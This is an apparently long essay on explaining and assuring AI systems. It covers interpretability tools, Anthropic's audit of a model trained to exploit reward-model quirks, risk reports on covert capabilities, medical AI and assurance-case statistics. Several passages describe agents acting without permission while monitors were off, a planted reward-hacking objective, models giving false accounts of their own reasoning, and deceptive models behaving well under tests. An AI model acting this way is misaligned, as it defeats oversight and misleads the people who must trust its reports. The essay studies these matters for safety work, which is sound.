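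A monitor can detect misbehavior only while it is running. Davies and Bearman describe an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as arguably the most significant acknowledged case of agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running at the time.

### Features, circuits and interventions

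If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, researchers need some way to study the computation itself. At each layer, a language model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, because the network packs many concepts into the same ones. Researchers therefore train a second program, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

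x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e.

In this equation, x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern, each a is how strongly that pattern is present, and e is the part of x that the patterns do not capture. Researchers call the patterns features and name each one by looking at the texts in which it is most active, so a feature that responds to Houston, cowboys and the Alamo might get the label "Texas". A circuit is a set of features that influence one another in producing an output.

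The labels researchers give to features and the circuits they propose are guesses. Researchers test them by changing a feature's strength while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as their account predicts. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this many times in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers proposed that the network first activates features for Texas and then uses them to find the capital. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

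This result is strong evidence for the proposed step, because swapping features unrelated to the state would be unlikely to have produced the capital of California. The experiment resembles changing the hospital code in the intensive-care model and rerunning it, except that the researchers first had to find the step's input inside the network.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In one case from the same work, a model's own description of its method differs from what the network does. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. The researchers traced two groups of features working in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum, in the low nineties. The other works like a memorised table for last digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for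 "9 plus 9", the last digit of the answer changed to 8, as the researchers' account predicts.

The researchers then asked the model how it had done the sum. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the model had presumably learned the description from texts that explain arithmetic to people. Its ability to add developed separately, through training on examples.

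The schoolbook account is a good justification but a false rationale. It is more useful than the true account to someone who only wants to check the answer, because she can follow it and confirm that the sum is 95. It is less useful to someone who wants to know when the model will fail. If the model carried digits, an answer wrong by exactly ten would suggest a forgotten carry, and 32 + 47 could not go wrong that way because it needs no carrying. If the model estimates the size and looks up the last digit, a poor estimate could make either sum wrong by ten.

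The model did the sum without writing anything down and gave this account only after it had answered, so the example doesn't show that chains of thought are false in general. If the model had written out the carrying first and used the result, the written steps might well have been part of how it reached the answer.

### Searching for a planted objective

Finding an unknown fault in a model is harder than explaining how it does a harmless task that researchers have chosen, such as adding two numbers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find such a fault. They trained a language model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One invented quirk was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further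 training taught the language model to exploit some of the quirks. It then began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three found the hidden aim, using techniques that included a sparse autoencoder, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

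An autoencoder can provide a lead in such a search. If features connected with reward models become active while the model is writing a cake recipe, an investigator can search the training data for reward models. But the three successful teams had both the training data and the network, so their success can't be credited to the internal tools alone. To separate the two contributions, someone would have to give one team only the network and another only the data.

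The audit shows that people with good access can find a planted objective, but with only four teams and one model, it is weak evidence of how often they would. It gives no false alarm rate, because no team examined a model without a hidden objective. It also didn't test how well the same people would find an objective that arose by accident and that no document describes.

### Amodei's case, and how much of a model researchers can see

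Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so nobody can rule out deception or a desire for power by inspecting their design. Behavioural tests do little to solve this, because a deceptive model could behave well during them. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would find most of a model's problems before release, and set 2027 as Anthropic's target for achieving this. He cited the contest to find planted faults as an early sign that the tools were becoming useful.

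His argument is strongest for cases that behavioural tests can't easily settle. Two models may give the same replies to every question a developer thinks to ask, one because it is honest and the other because it detects a test. If their internal computations differ, examining those computations is a way to tell the models apart.

The tools leave out much of the network. Amodei himself wrote that researchers had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and tracing a circuit took hours of work even for a short prompt. A deceptive aim could be in the term e in the equation, or in something nobody has had time to examine.

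Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, concluded in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability methods are worth having as one safeguard among several, but can't provide high confidence that a model is safe. His team had also cut back its work on sparse autoencoders that year, after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests. The doubt remains despite progress since then. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman still described a method as informative as reading the chain of thought only as a future possibility.

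An intervention on a known circuit should therefore carry much more weight than a search for an unknown aim. Swapping Texas for California supports a specific claim about one step. Finding no sign of deception among the labelled features is only weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive, because the search covers only some of its features.

### What developers claim on this basis

Anthropic's published risk assessments give this evidence a modest role. The February edition of the company's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on "exploratory" interpretability investigations. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, concluded that the risk of a model called Claude Mythos Preview autonomously causing serious harm was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The argument combines many kinds of evidence, including audits of behaviour, checks on the training data and experience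 with earlier models.

Anthropic discusses interpretability as part of its experience with earlier models. It argues that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 probably had no dangerous hidden goals, because they weren't capable enough to hide them across so much use without leaving some warning sign. It adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount" of interpretability work it has done on recent models. Here, the interpretability work adds some support to a claim about recent models that already rested on other grounds. To extend the claim to Mythos Preview, Anthropic must also argue that it developed the new model in much the same way as the earlier ones. It gives that argument less weight than before, because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases.

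Written reasoning also matters to the case, because a model that has to write down a complicated plan to carry it out gives a monitor something to read. If the model can plan without writing, an innocent chain of thought is much weaker evidence that there is no plan. The capabilities Anthropic assessed included "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping".

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they did not credit the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards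 or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, the report's findings are weak evidence of low risk by the likelihood test from safety engineering. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

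Jurkovic and colleagues call their review for METR relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could also draw on its own measurements of the model. Outsiders could not repeat either review. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

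METR's agreement rests mostly on what the models could not yet do, so it is not an endorsement of what Anthropic saw inside them or read in their reasoning. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

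## Whether justified trust needs an explanation at all

METR could judge the risk from Anthropic's models to be low without a full explanation of how they work. Philosophers disagree about whether such confidence can be justified. Some hold that a good enough record of correct answers justifies trust. Others hold that people also need to understand why a system gives its answers, at least when a mistake could damage someone's health or take away their liberty.

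### The case for reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, develop a version of the first view for computer simulations. They start from a sceptical problem. A simulation runs through far more steps than anyone could check. If people are justified in believing a result only once they have checked the steps behind it, nobody is justified in believing most simulation results.

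Their answer, computational reliabilism, drops the demand to check every step. It adapts a theory from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely tomorrow, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. Applied to the intensive-care model, the argument is:

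1. A doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that is right most of the time.
2. People can find out that a model is right most of the time without following its calculations.
3. So a doctor can be justified in believing the output of a model that nobody can follow.

In Goldman's theory the doctor doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and want researchers to have reasons for thinking so. They name four sources of such reasons:

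- verification and validation, which check that the software solves its equations correctly and that its results match the real world closely enough for the intended use;
- robustness analysis, in which researchers see whether several different models agree and then look for the shared structure that makes them agree;
- a history of earlier successes and failures with the same techniques;
- expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the range of results that people should accept.

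Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own and validation much stronger, but they offer no way to measure either. They also admit that each source needs support from something else, since a validation test depends on the quality of its instruments and statistics, and that they can't say where this chain of support ends. Explanations have the same problem, because somebody has to validate the explanation method too.

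Robustness analysis is harder to apply to neural networks than to simulations. Durán and Formanek illustrate it with two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, which agreed closely on when infections would peak. In one, the share of people infected was 5–10% higher, and researchers traced the difference to that simulation's simpler assumptions about who meets whom. They could do this because people had written down the assumptions of both simulations. Neural networks don't come with a list of assumptions, so it is harder to trace why two of them disagree about a patient. If two networks agree, they may both have learned the same shortcut from the same records.

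*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Durán now sorts the signs of reliability into technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge and practice, and acceptance by the relevant communities after testing and debate. He does not think accuracy alone is enough. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output would justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects it to the curve of a person's mouth.

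Few people would disagree with that verdict, but it is awkward for a theory built on reliability. If the network were right about nearly every new face, Goldman's theory would count its outputs as justified. Durán rejects them because he knows what the network measures and what crime is. This is a modest understanding of the inputs and the task, not of the network's calculations. A stricter reliabilist could reject the outputs without it, by arguing that a high score on one collection of photographs doesn't show how the network would do on other people.

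### The analogy with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Some argue that if doctors can be justified in prescribing a drug that nobody can explain, they can also be justified in using a model that nobody can explain, as long as it has passed equally good tests. Holm (2023) calls this the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*.

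Medicine also has cases in which a plausible explanation did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers generally have a theory of why they should work. By the likelihood test, such a theory is therefore weak evidence that a drug works.

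An explanation of a treatment describes how it affects the body, whereas an attribution chart describes how a model computes a score. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods for explaining models are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and advise against requiring explainability for clinical use. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* also recommends studying how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

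The analogy with drugs works only if hospitals test models as thoroughly as regulators test drugs. In a drug trial, researchers choose at random which patients get the drug, then compare outcomes between those who got it and those who didn't. Developers often just compare a model's predictions with past records, which shows whether the predictions were right but not whether using them helps anyone. The equivalent of a drug trial would assign wards at random to work with or without the intensive-care model, then compare deaths and bed use.

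People who favour validation can also interpret the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death as a case of missing validation. The model was accurate under existing care, but nobody had validated it for triage. On this view, the remedy is to restrict a model to the exact use it was tested for. That would have protected the patients, but the researchers noticed the problem because a readable rule revealed it.

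A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can depend on local habits such as Hospital B's referrals. Durán describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but a hospital in Seoul couldn't rely on the American record. A model's accuracy can also change over time. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi herself warns that a new disease could make a model's predictions wrong before anyone updates it.

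### What a track record leaves open

Even a long record in the right hospital may not settle how far to trust a particular output. Suppose the intensive-care model was right about 900 of 1,000 test patients. The 1,000 included 50 people over 60 whom Hospital B had referred with normal oxygen, and the model was right about only 25 of them. When another such patient arrives, the doctor could put the model's reliability at 90%, based on all 1,000 patients, or at 50%, based on those 50.

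Every output belongs to many groups, and a process can be reliable for some of them and unreliable for others. Philosophers call the question of which group to judge it by the generality problem. The natural answer is the narrowest group that makes a difference, but testers can't examine every combination of age, oxygen, hospital, medication and so on. They have to know or guess which combinations matter, so choosing the right test takes some understanding.

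A reliabilist can reply that testers need to understand the setting more than the model. A doctor who knows why Hospital B sends its patients would think to test them separately, even if she had never seen an attribution chart. An explanation could suggest the same test to someone who didn't know about the referrals. In either case, the test result justifies relying on the model or rejecting it, and an explanation that suggested the test is no longer needed once someone has run it.

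This reply is convincing for conditions that people can test, but it doesn't help with those nobody has tested. An engineer can be confident that a bridge will hold a load it has never carried, because she knows how steel behaves under stress and can calculate the effect of the load. Nobody has a comparable theory of how the intensive-care network will treat patients unlike those in its training data. A reliabilist therefore has to limit her trust to tested conditions and keep checking whether they still hold. To trust the model beyond those conditions, she would need a reason to expect the same performance, and that reason would have to include some account of how the model or the disease works.

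Holm's objection is different and concerns what doctors owe their patients. He takes a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque AI recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She and her doctor are supposed to decide together, and Holm argues that they can't do so properly if the doctor can only tell her that the system is very accurate. He accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a validated system, but not when the decision is shared.

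The patient needs more than an accuracy figure, but it is less clear that she needs an account of how the model works. To weigh the operation against the alternatives, she has to know how likely each is to succeed and how it would affect her life. A model could supply well-tested survival estimates for every option without anyone knowing how it reached them. If she asks why the operation offers the best chance, she is asking about her cancer, and a chart showing that the model gave 30 points to tumour size would not explain that. Holm's argument is stronger as a case against letting a model choose the treatment, because, as he points out, the right choice also depends on what matters to her, which no prediction can settle.

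### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Both sides so far have assumed that the model is a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the assumption. She argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that developers should build interpretable models from the start. Her case depends on three claims:

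1. A separate explanation that is simpler than the model must misdescribe it somewhere.
2. When the stakes are high, people can't afford to rely on an explanation that may be wrong about the case in front of them.
3. Developers can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.

The evidence on fidelity supports Rudin's worry about separate explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that such explanations can contradict one another about the same prediction. But an explanation can leave things out and still be accurate. The statement "From another hospital, her risk would have been 40%" is much simpler than the network and exactly true of it. Rudin's objection applies best to explanations meant to summarise how a model works, and less well to single statements that a developer can check by running the model again.

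Her argument depends most on her claim about accuracy, because with two equally accurate models there would be little reason to choose the opaque one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and says that most people never try to build an alternative. The evidence is encouraging for data in tables, where Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model was slightly more accurate than a random forest. Developers have had much less success with scans, speech and open-ended text, and nobody has a readable equivalent of a large language model.

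As an example of what can go wrong, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* cites the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's proprietary model. Either using a readable model or comparing the proprietary model's figures with readings from air monitors might have prevented mistakes, so the case supports validation as much as interpretability.

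When an interpretable model is less accurate, its extra errors harm someone. Suppose a black box misses 80 of 1,000 cancers and a readable model misses 120. Choosing the readable model makes sense only if doctors who can follow its reasoning catch at least 40 of the cancers it misses. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against writers who call a preference for it a potentially "lethal prejudice". Defenders of interpretability can reasonably point out that an accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore or misread it.

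But doctors may not catch the extra errors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute recounts an experiment in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious mistakes when they could see its formula than when the model was a black box. The researchers who found the asthma pattern, by contrast, were studying a model before release and had time to question each part of it. Interpretability seems more useful to people inspecting a model than to people using it under pressure.

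Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, build on that kind of inspection. Their system picks out potentially harmful genetic variants with a list of readable rules, and the first rule that applies decides the outcome. Each rule is labeled with the kind of evidence it uses, and a program checks the labels before any rule runs. The program rejects, for example, a rule that uses evidence about a whole gene where it should use evidence about one variant.

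In a demonstration, the rules reduced about 5.6 million variants to 55, and a reviewer could see which rule had selected each one. That makes the decisions easy to audit, but it doesn't show that the 55 were the right ones. Bouzinier and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and have not tried it in a live clinic. The approach also needs experts who can write the rules down, or a program that can propose readable ones, so it suits genetics better than reading scans.

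### A defence of post hoc explanations

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to both Rudin and Ghassemi. Oh accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations, but argues that science has always learned from approximations. Holm mentions a standard example, the ideal gas law, which falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another but predicts the behaviour of real gases well under ordinary conditions.

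Physicists can rely on the ideal gas law because they know roughly where it becomes inaccurate, at high pressures and low temperatures. Oh's "bounded factivity" similarly requires an explanation to be true within limits that its users openly acknowledge. He concedes that he has no measurable criteria for setting those limits. Nobody can yet say where most explanations of neural networks stop being accurate.

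His main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Post hoc explanations suggested that their best network relied less on the cells that produce insulin, the usual focus of diabetes research, than on other hormone-producing cells and nerve tissue. They also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that make these hormones, and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

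The explanation was useful there even if it misdescribed the network, because the researchers then measured the tissue itself. A doctor deciding whether to believe a 70% risk score can't measure the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. Oh limits his defence to scientific research, where it is persuasive. It gives a hospital good reason to use explanations to form hypotheses about a model, as long as someone tests those hypotheses.

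Oh also argues that Rudin's interpretable models are no better in principle, because they simplify the world much as a post hoc explanation simplifies a model. However, a hospital can test an interpretable model directly against what happens to patients. A separate explanation adds another source of error because it may not match the model it explains. If a network is right in 90% of cases and a simpler model used to explain it agrees with it in 90%, the simpler model may be right in as few as 80%.

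### Treating an explanation as a scientific theory

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a position between these camps. It draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that scientists can accept a theory if it fits everything they have observed, without believing what it claims about things nobody can observe. A theory of a black box would be a readable stand-in that matches the model's output in every recorded case. If a new case contradicts the theory, the people who maintain it have to revise it by a published procedure and document the change.

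This is stricter than ordinary practice, where developers accept a stand-in that usually agrees with the model. It is also more modest, because Müller and colleagues don't claim to have found the network's real reasoning or to know what it will do in cases they haven't seen. Doctors, auditors and patients would all get explanations from the same maintained record, so they would be less likely to receive conflicting ones.

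Müller and colleagues tried the idea on a small network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes by age. For each animal, their program uses LIME to select up to three measurements that influenced the network's answer. It then looks for a rule that covers those measurements and predicts that answer. If there is no such rule, it extends an existing one or writes a new one. If a rule gives the wrong answer, the program breaks it up and reassigns its cases.

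After 4,177 animals and 187 revisions, 20 rules reproduced all of the network's recorded answers. That is far more useful than a list of 4,177 cases, which would also have matched perfectly. But the rules depend on LIME, whose random sampling might pick different measurements for the same animal on another run. And although the rules matched the network perfectly, the network itself was only 64% accurate on validation data.

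A hospital with such a theory of its intensive-care network would know exactly which recorded patients got high scores because of the hospital code, provided the theory's rules used the code. But the theory would not help the hospital notice if Hospital B began sending milder cases. The network would still score patients in the same way and the theory would still match it, so only the patients' outcomes would show that something had changed.

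### Reasons owed to the person affected

Some people deserve an explanation whether or not it makes anyone's trust more justified. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan, and the bank tells her it would have approved the loan if her income were €34,000. She earns €36,000, but the bank has recorded €30,000, so the explanation lets her spot the mistake and have it corrected. A more accurate model would not have helped her, because the error was in the data it received.

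Under US law, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, and may not just say that the applicant's score was too low. The European Union's rules are broader but less clear, and they are spread over several laws. Some cover particular areas, such as recommender systems and platform work. For a refused loan, the main ones are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

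| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Applies since 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same decisions, where a contract or consent permits them | A human to review the decision, and a chance to contest it | Applies since 2018 |
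| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those a person makes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain |

For years, lawyers disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital, which is part of the law's non-binding introduction. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data.

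The court also said that a company can't satisfy Article 15 by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The explanation must cover what the company actually did, so a plausible justification that played no part in the decision would not comply.

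Article 86 of the AI Act could help people whom the GDPR leaves out, because it also covers cases where a human makes the final decision with a system's help. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and emergency triage. But the EU has moved to postpone the rules that define and govern listed high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is not among those rules, but it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it before then. A person refused credit today has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

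A bank can comply with all of these rules and still use a bad model. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 applicants would repay a loan. One bank's model wrongly refuses 45 of those 900, and another's wrongly refuses 270. Both banks send every refused applicant an accurate letter stating what would have changed the result. An inspector who reads only the letters can't tell which model is better, because both banks' letters are accurate. People whom a model wrongly approved don't get a letter, and they have little reason to complain.

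The results of appeals made after the letters go out can be more informative. If reviewers overturn 40 of every 100 contested refusals at one bank and 3 of every 100 at the other, the inspector has good reason to examine the first bank's model and data. She would still have to allow for differences in who complains and how strict the reviewers are.

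## What explanations contribute to an assurance case

An inspector who has a bank's refusal letters, appeal results and error rates still has to combine them into one judgement about the model. Safety engineers do this kind of work by writing an assurance case, which argues from evidence that a system has a required property. If the property is safety, they call it a safety case. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and people now write them for aircraft, cars, health software and high-rise buildings.

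### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case starts with a claim about a particular use. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes a standard definition under which the system must work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". A case for using the intensive-care network at one hospital therefore doesn't cover its use at another. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that people need grounds for confidence that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks.

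The hospital might claim that, over the next year, the network will make a grave error for fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its pneumonia patients. Because the network also makes many smaller errors, the hospital has to define a grave one, such as a score that would have put a patient in the wrong kind of bed and caused serious harm. Engineers then split the claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test report, to support it directly. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Engineers often draw the claims, argument and evidence as a diagram. The two most popular notations are Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Argument-Evidence, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

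A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. For example, if all the test patients came in summer, a reviewer could object that winter patients are older and sicker. The hospital can then run more tests, limit its claim to summer or change the system. If it can't do any of these, it shouldn't use the network.

In an assurance case, the developer has to write down what else, besides the test results, must be true for the system to be fit for use. Reviewers can then challenge these assumptions, which they would have to work out for themselves if they had only test reports. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends assurance cases for auditing AI partly because they help people identify their assumptions about the setting.

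Bloomfield and Rushby are especially strict about assumptions in Assurance 2.0. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. "The network made no grave errors in testing" does not entail "the network will make very few next year". The hospital therefore has to add a claim that next year's patients will resemble the test patients in every respect that affects the network's errors, and find evidence for it.

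### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the hospital runs the network on 3,000 patients without showing doctors the scores, and a panel later finds no grave errors. If the chance of a grave error is p for each patient, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the error rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 patients the bound is 1 in 1,000, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a clean run of this length would happen at most about 5% of the time.

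The hospital gets this result without any explanation of the network, but it would need 3 million patients to show a rate below 1 in a million. If the panel had found one grave error, the bound would have been about 0.16%, and the hospital would have needed about 4,700 patients in total, with no second grave error, to bring it back to 0.1%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent from one patient to the next, that the panel recognises every grave error and that nobody changes the network. It also assumes that the test patients are a random sample of the patients the network will be used on, which is the weakest part of the hospital's case. Only 180 of the 3,000 test patients came from Hospital B, so for them alone the bound is 3/180, or about 1.7%. None of the 180 was a mild case, because Hospital B treated those itself, so the tests give no bound for its mild cases.

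If Hospital B starts sending its mild cases, they might make up 90 of the next 3,000 patients. Inflated scores could cause grave errors for 9 of them. Those errors alone would make the error rate 0.3%, three times the bound, even though the hospital did its calculation correctly. The hospital could have tested thousands more of the old mix of patients without discovering the problem.

### An argument pattern for interpretability

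The claim that new patients will resemble the tested ones in the relevant respects is a natural place for an explanation, because the hospital has to know which respects are relevant to the network. But it first has to show that the explanation is good enough for the purpose. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable outline for that part of the case. The developer claims that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and supports this with three further claims:

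- **Right method:** the method gives the kind of explanation that people need, and describes the model faithfully enough.
- **Right context:** the right people get the explanation, at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

The meaning of "sufficiently" depends on the purpose. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* contrasts a project that has to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one where an accident would be unacceptable and people need to predict the model's behaviour. The hospital needs prediction because its claim is about next year's patients.

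Ward and Habli apply the outline to a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease with two neural networks. One turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and the other uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in much the same order, so they can follow the system's logic even though nobody has interpreted either network. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition, since it is the system's actual structure, but it doesn't tell a clinician how the second network gets from even a correct map to the diagnosis. The map is more useful as something to check. If it shows fluid where the scan shows healthy tissue, the clinician has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

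Ward and Habli warn that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead people, partly because they don't capture causes and can vary a lot when the input changes slightly. They left trying their assurance case outline with practitioners to future work. The outline's top claim is about interpretability, so a developer who establishes it still has to connect it to a claim about safety.

### A safety argument for a ventilator model

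In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) use three kinds of post hoc explanation as evidence in a safety argument. Their model predicts when an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The researchers chose a neural network because it had an AUC of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression, the best of the interpretable models they tried.

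The researchers used an influence function, which estimates how much each training case affects a prediction, to decide whether to train the network on patients who had needed their breathing tube put back within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them was wrong about that patient, and the influence function ranked three of them among the 15 training cases most harmful to that prediction. The researchers therefore left the group out. One test patient is weak evidence for that decision, and a reviewer could raise the defeater that the network has now been trained on no examples of patients for whom removing the tube went wrong.

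Jia and colleagues ranked the network's inputs by influence to show that it relied on medically relevant factors. Sedation came first and the oxygen concentration in the supplied air second, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians and a published checklist supported this ranking. But a global ranking can hide misuse of an input in a small group of patients. Jia and colleagues also give only general reasons for choosing the ranking method and don't report a fidelity test on this network.

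The researchers used counterfactuals to assess robustness. The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93 for staying on the ventilator, and a program found three altered versions of her record that would reverse the prediction. The smallest alteration changed five inputs, which the researchers took as a sign that the prediction was hard to overturn. However, reversing it with five changes doesn't show that fewer would fail. They would need a search that ruled out every smaller change.

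Jia and colleagues accept that one patient is not enough to establish robustness, and they mark that part of their diagram as unfinished, along with the parts on data quality and software correctness. Showing readers what is missing is a good reason to write a safety case. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety, and that a hospital will often need clinical trials before using such a model. They also want developers to generate new explanations whenever they update the model.

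### The hospital's own case

If the intensive-care network ignores the hospital code, a change in referrals can affect its scores only through the patients' ages and oxygen levels. The hospital can easily check whether those stay within the ranges it tested. The scores could still be wrong, for instance if the new patients have an illness that oxygen levels reflect poorly, but the hospital would have ruled out one important difference. To use an explanation in this way, the hospital has to establish four sub-claims.

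| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the explanation correctly describes how the network uses the code | Staff change the code in all 3,000 records, and no score moves by more than a point | Scores move, although the chart gives the code no weight |
| Coverage: the cases examined include the kinds expected in use | Staff add invented records of mild cases from Hospital B | The network uses the code only in a combination that nobody tried |
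| A competent reader: someone can recognise a problem | The reviewer knows the region's referral habits and has found planted faults before | The reviewer knows statistics but not the local hospitals |
| Same version: the explanation and the tests describe the network in use | Version numbers match in the logs | The supplier retrained the network after the tests |

The argument needs all four. If the hospital were 90% sure of each, and its doubts were independent, it would be only about 66% sure that all four were true.

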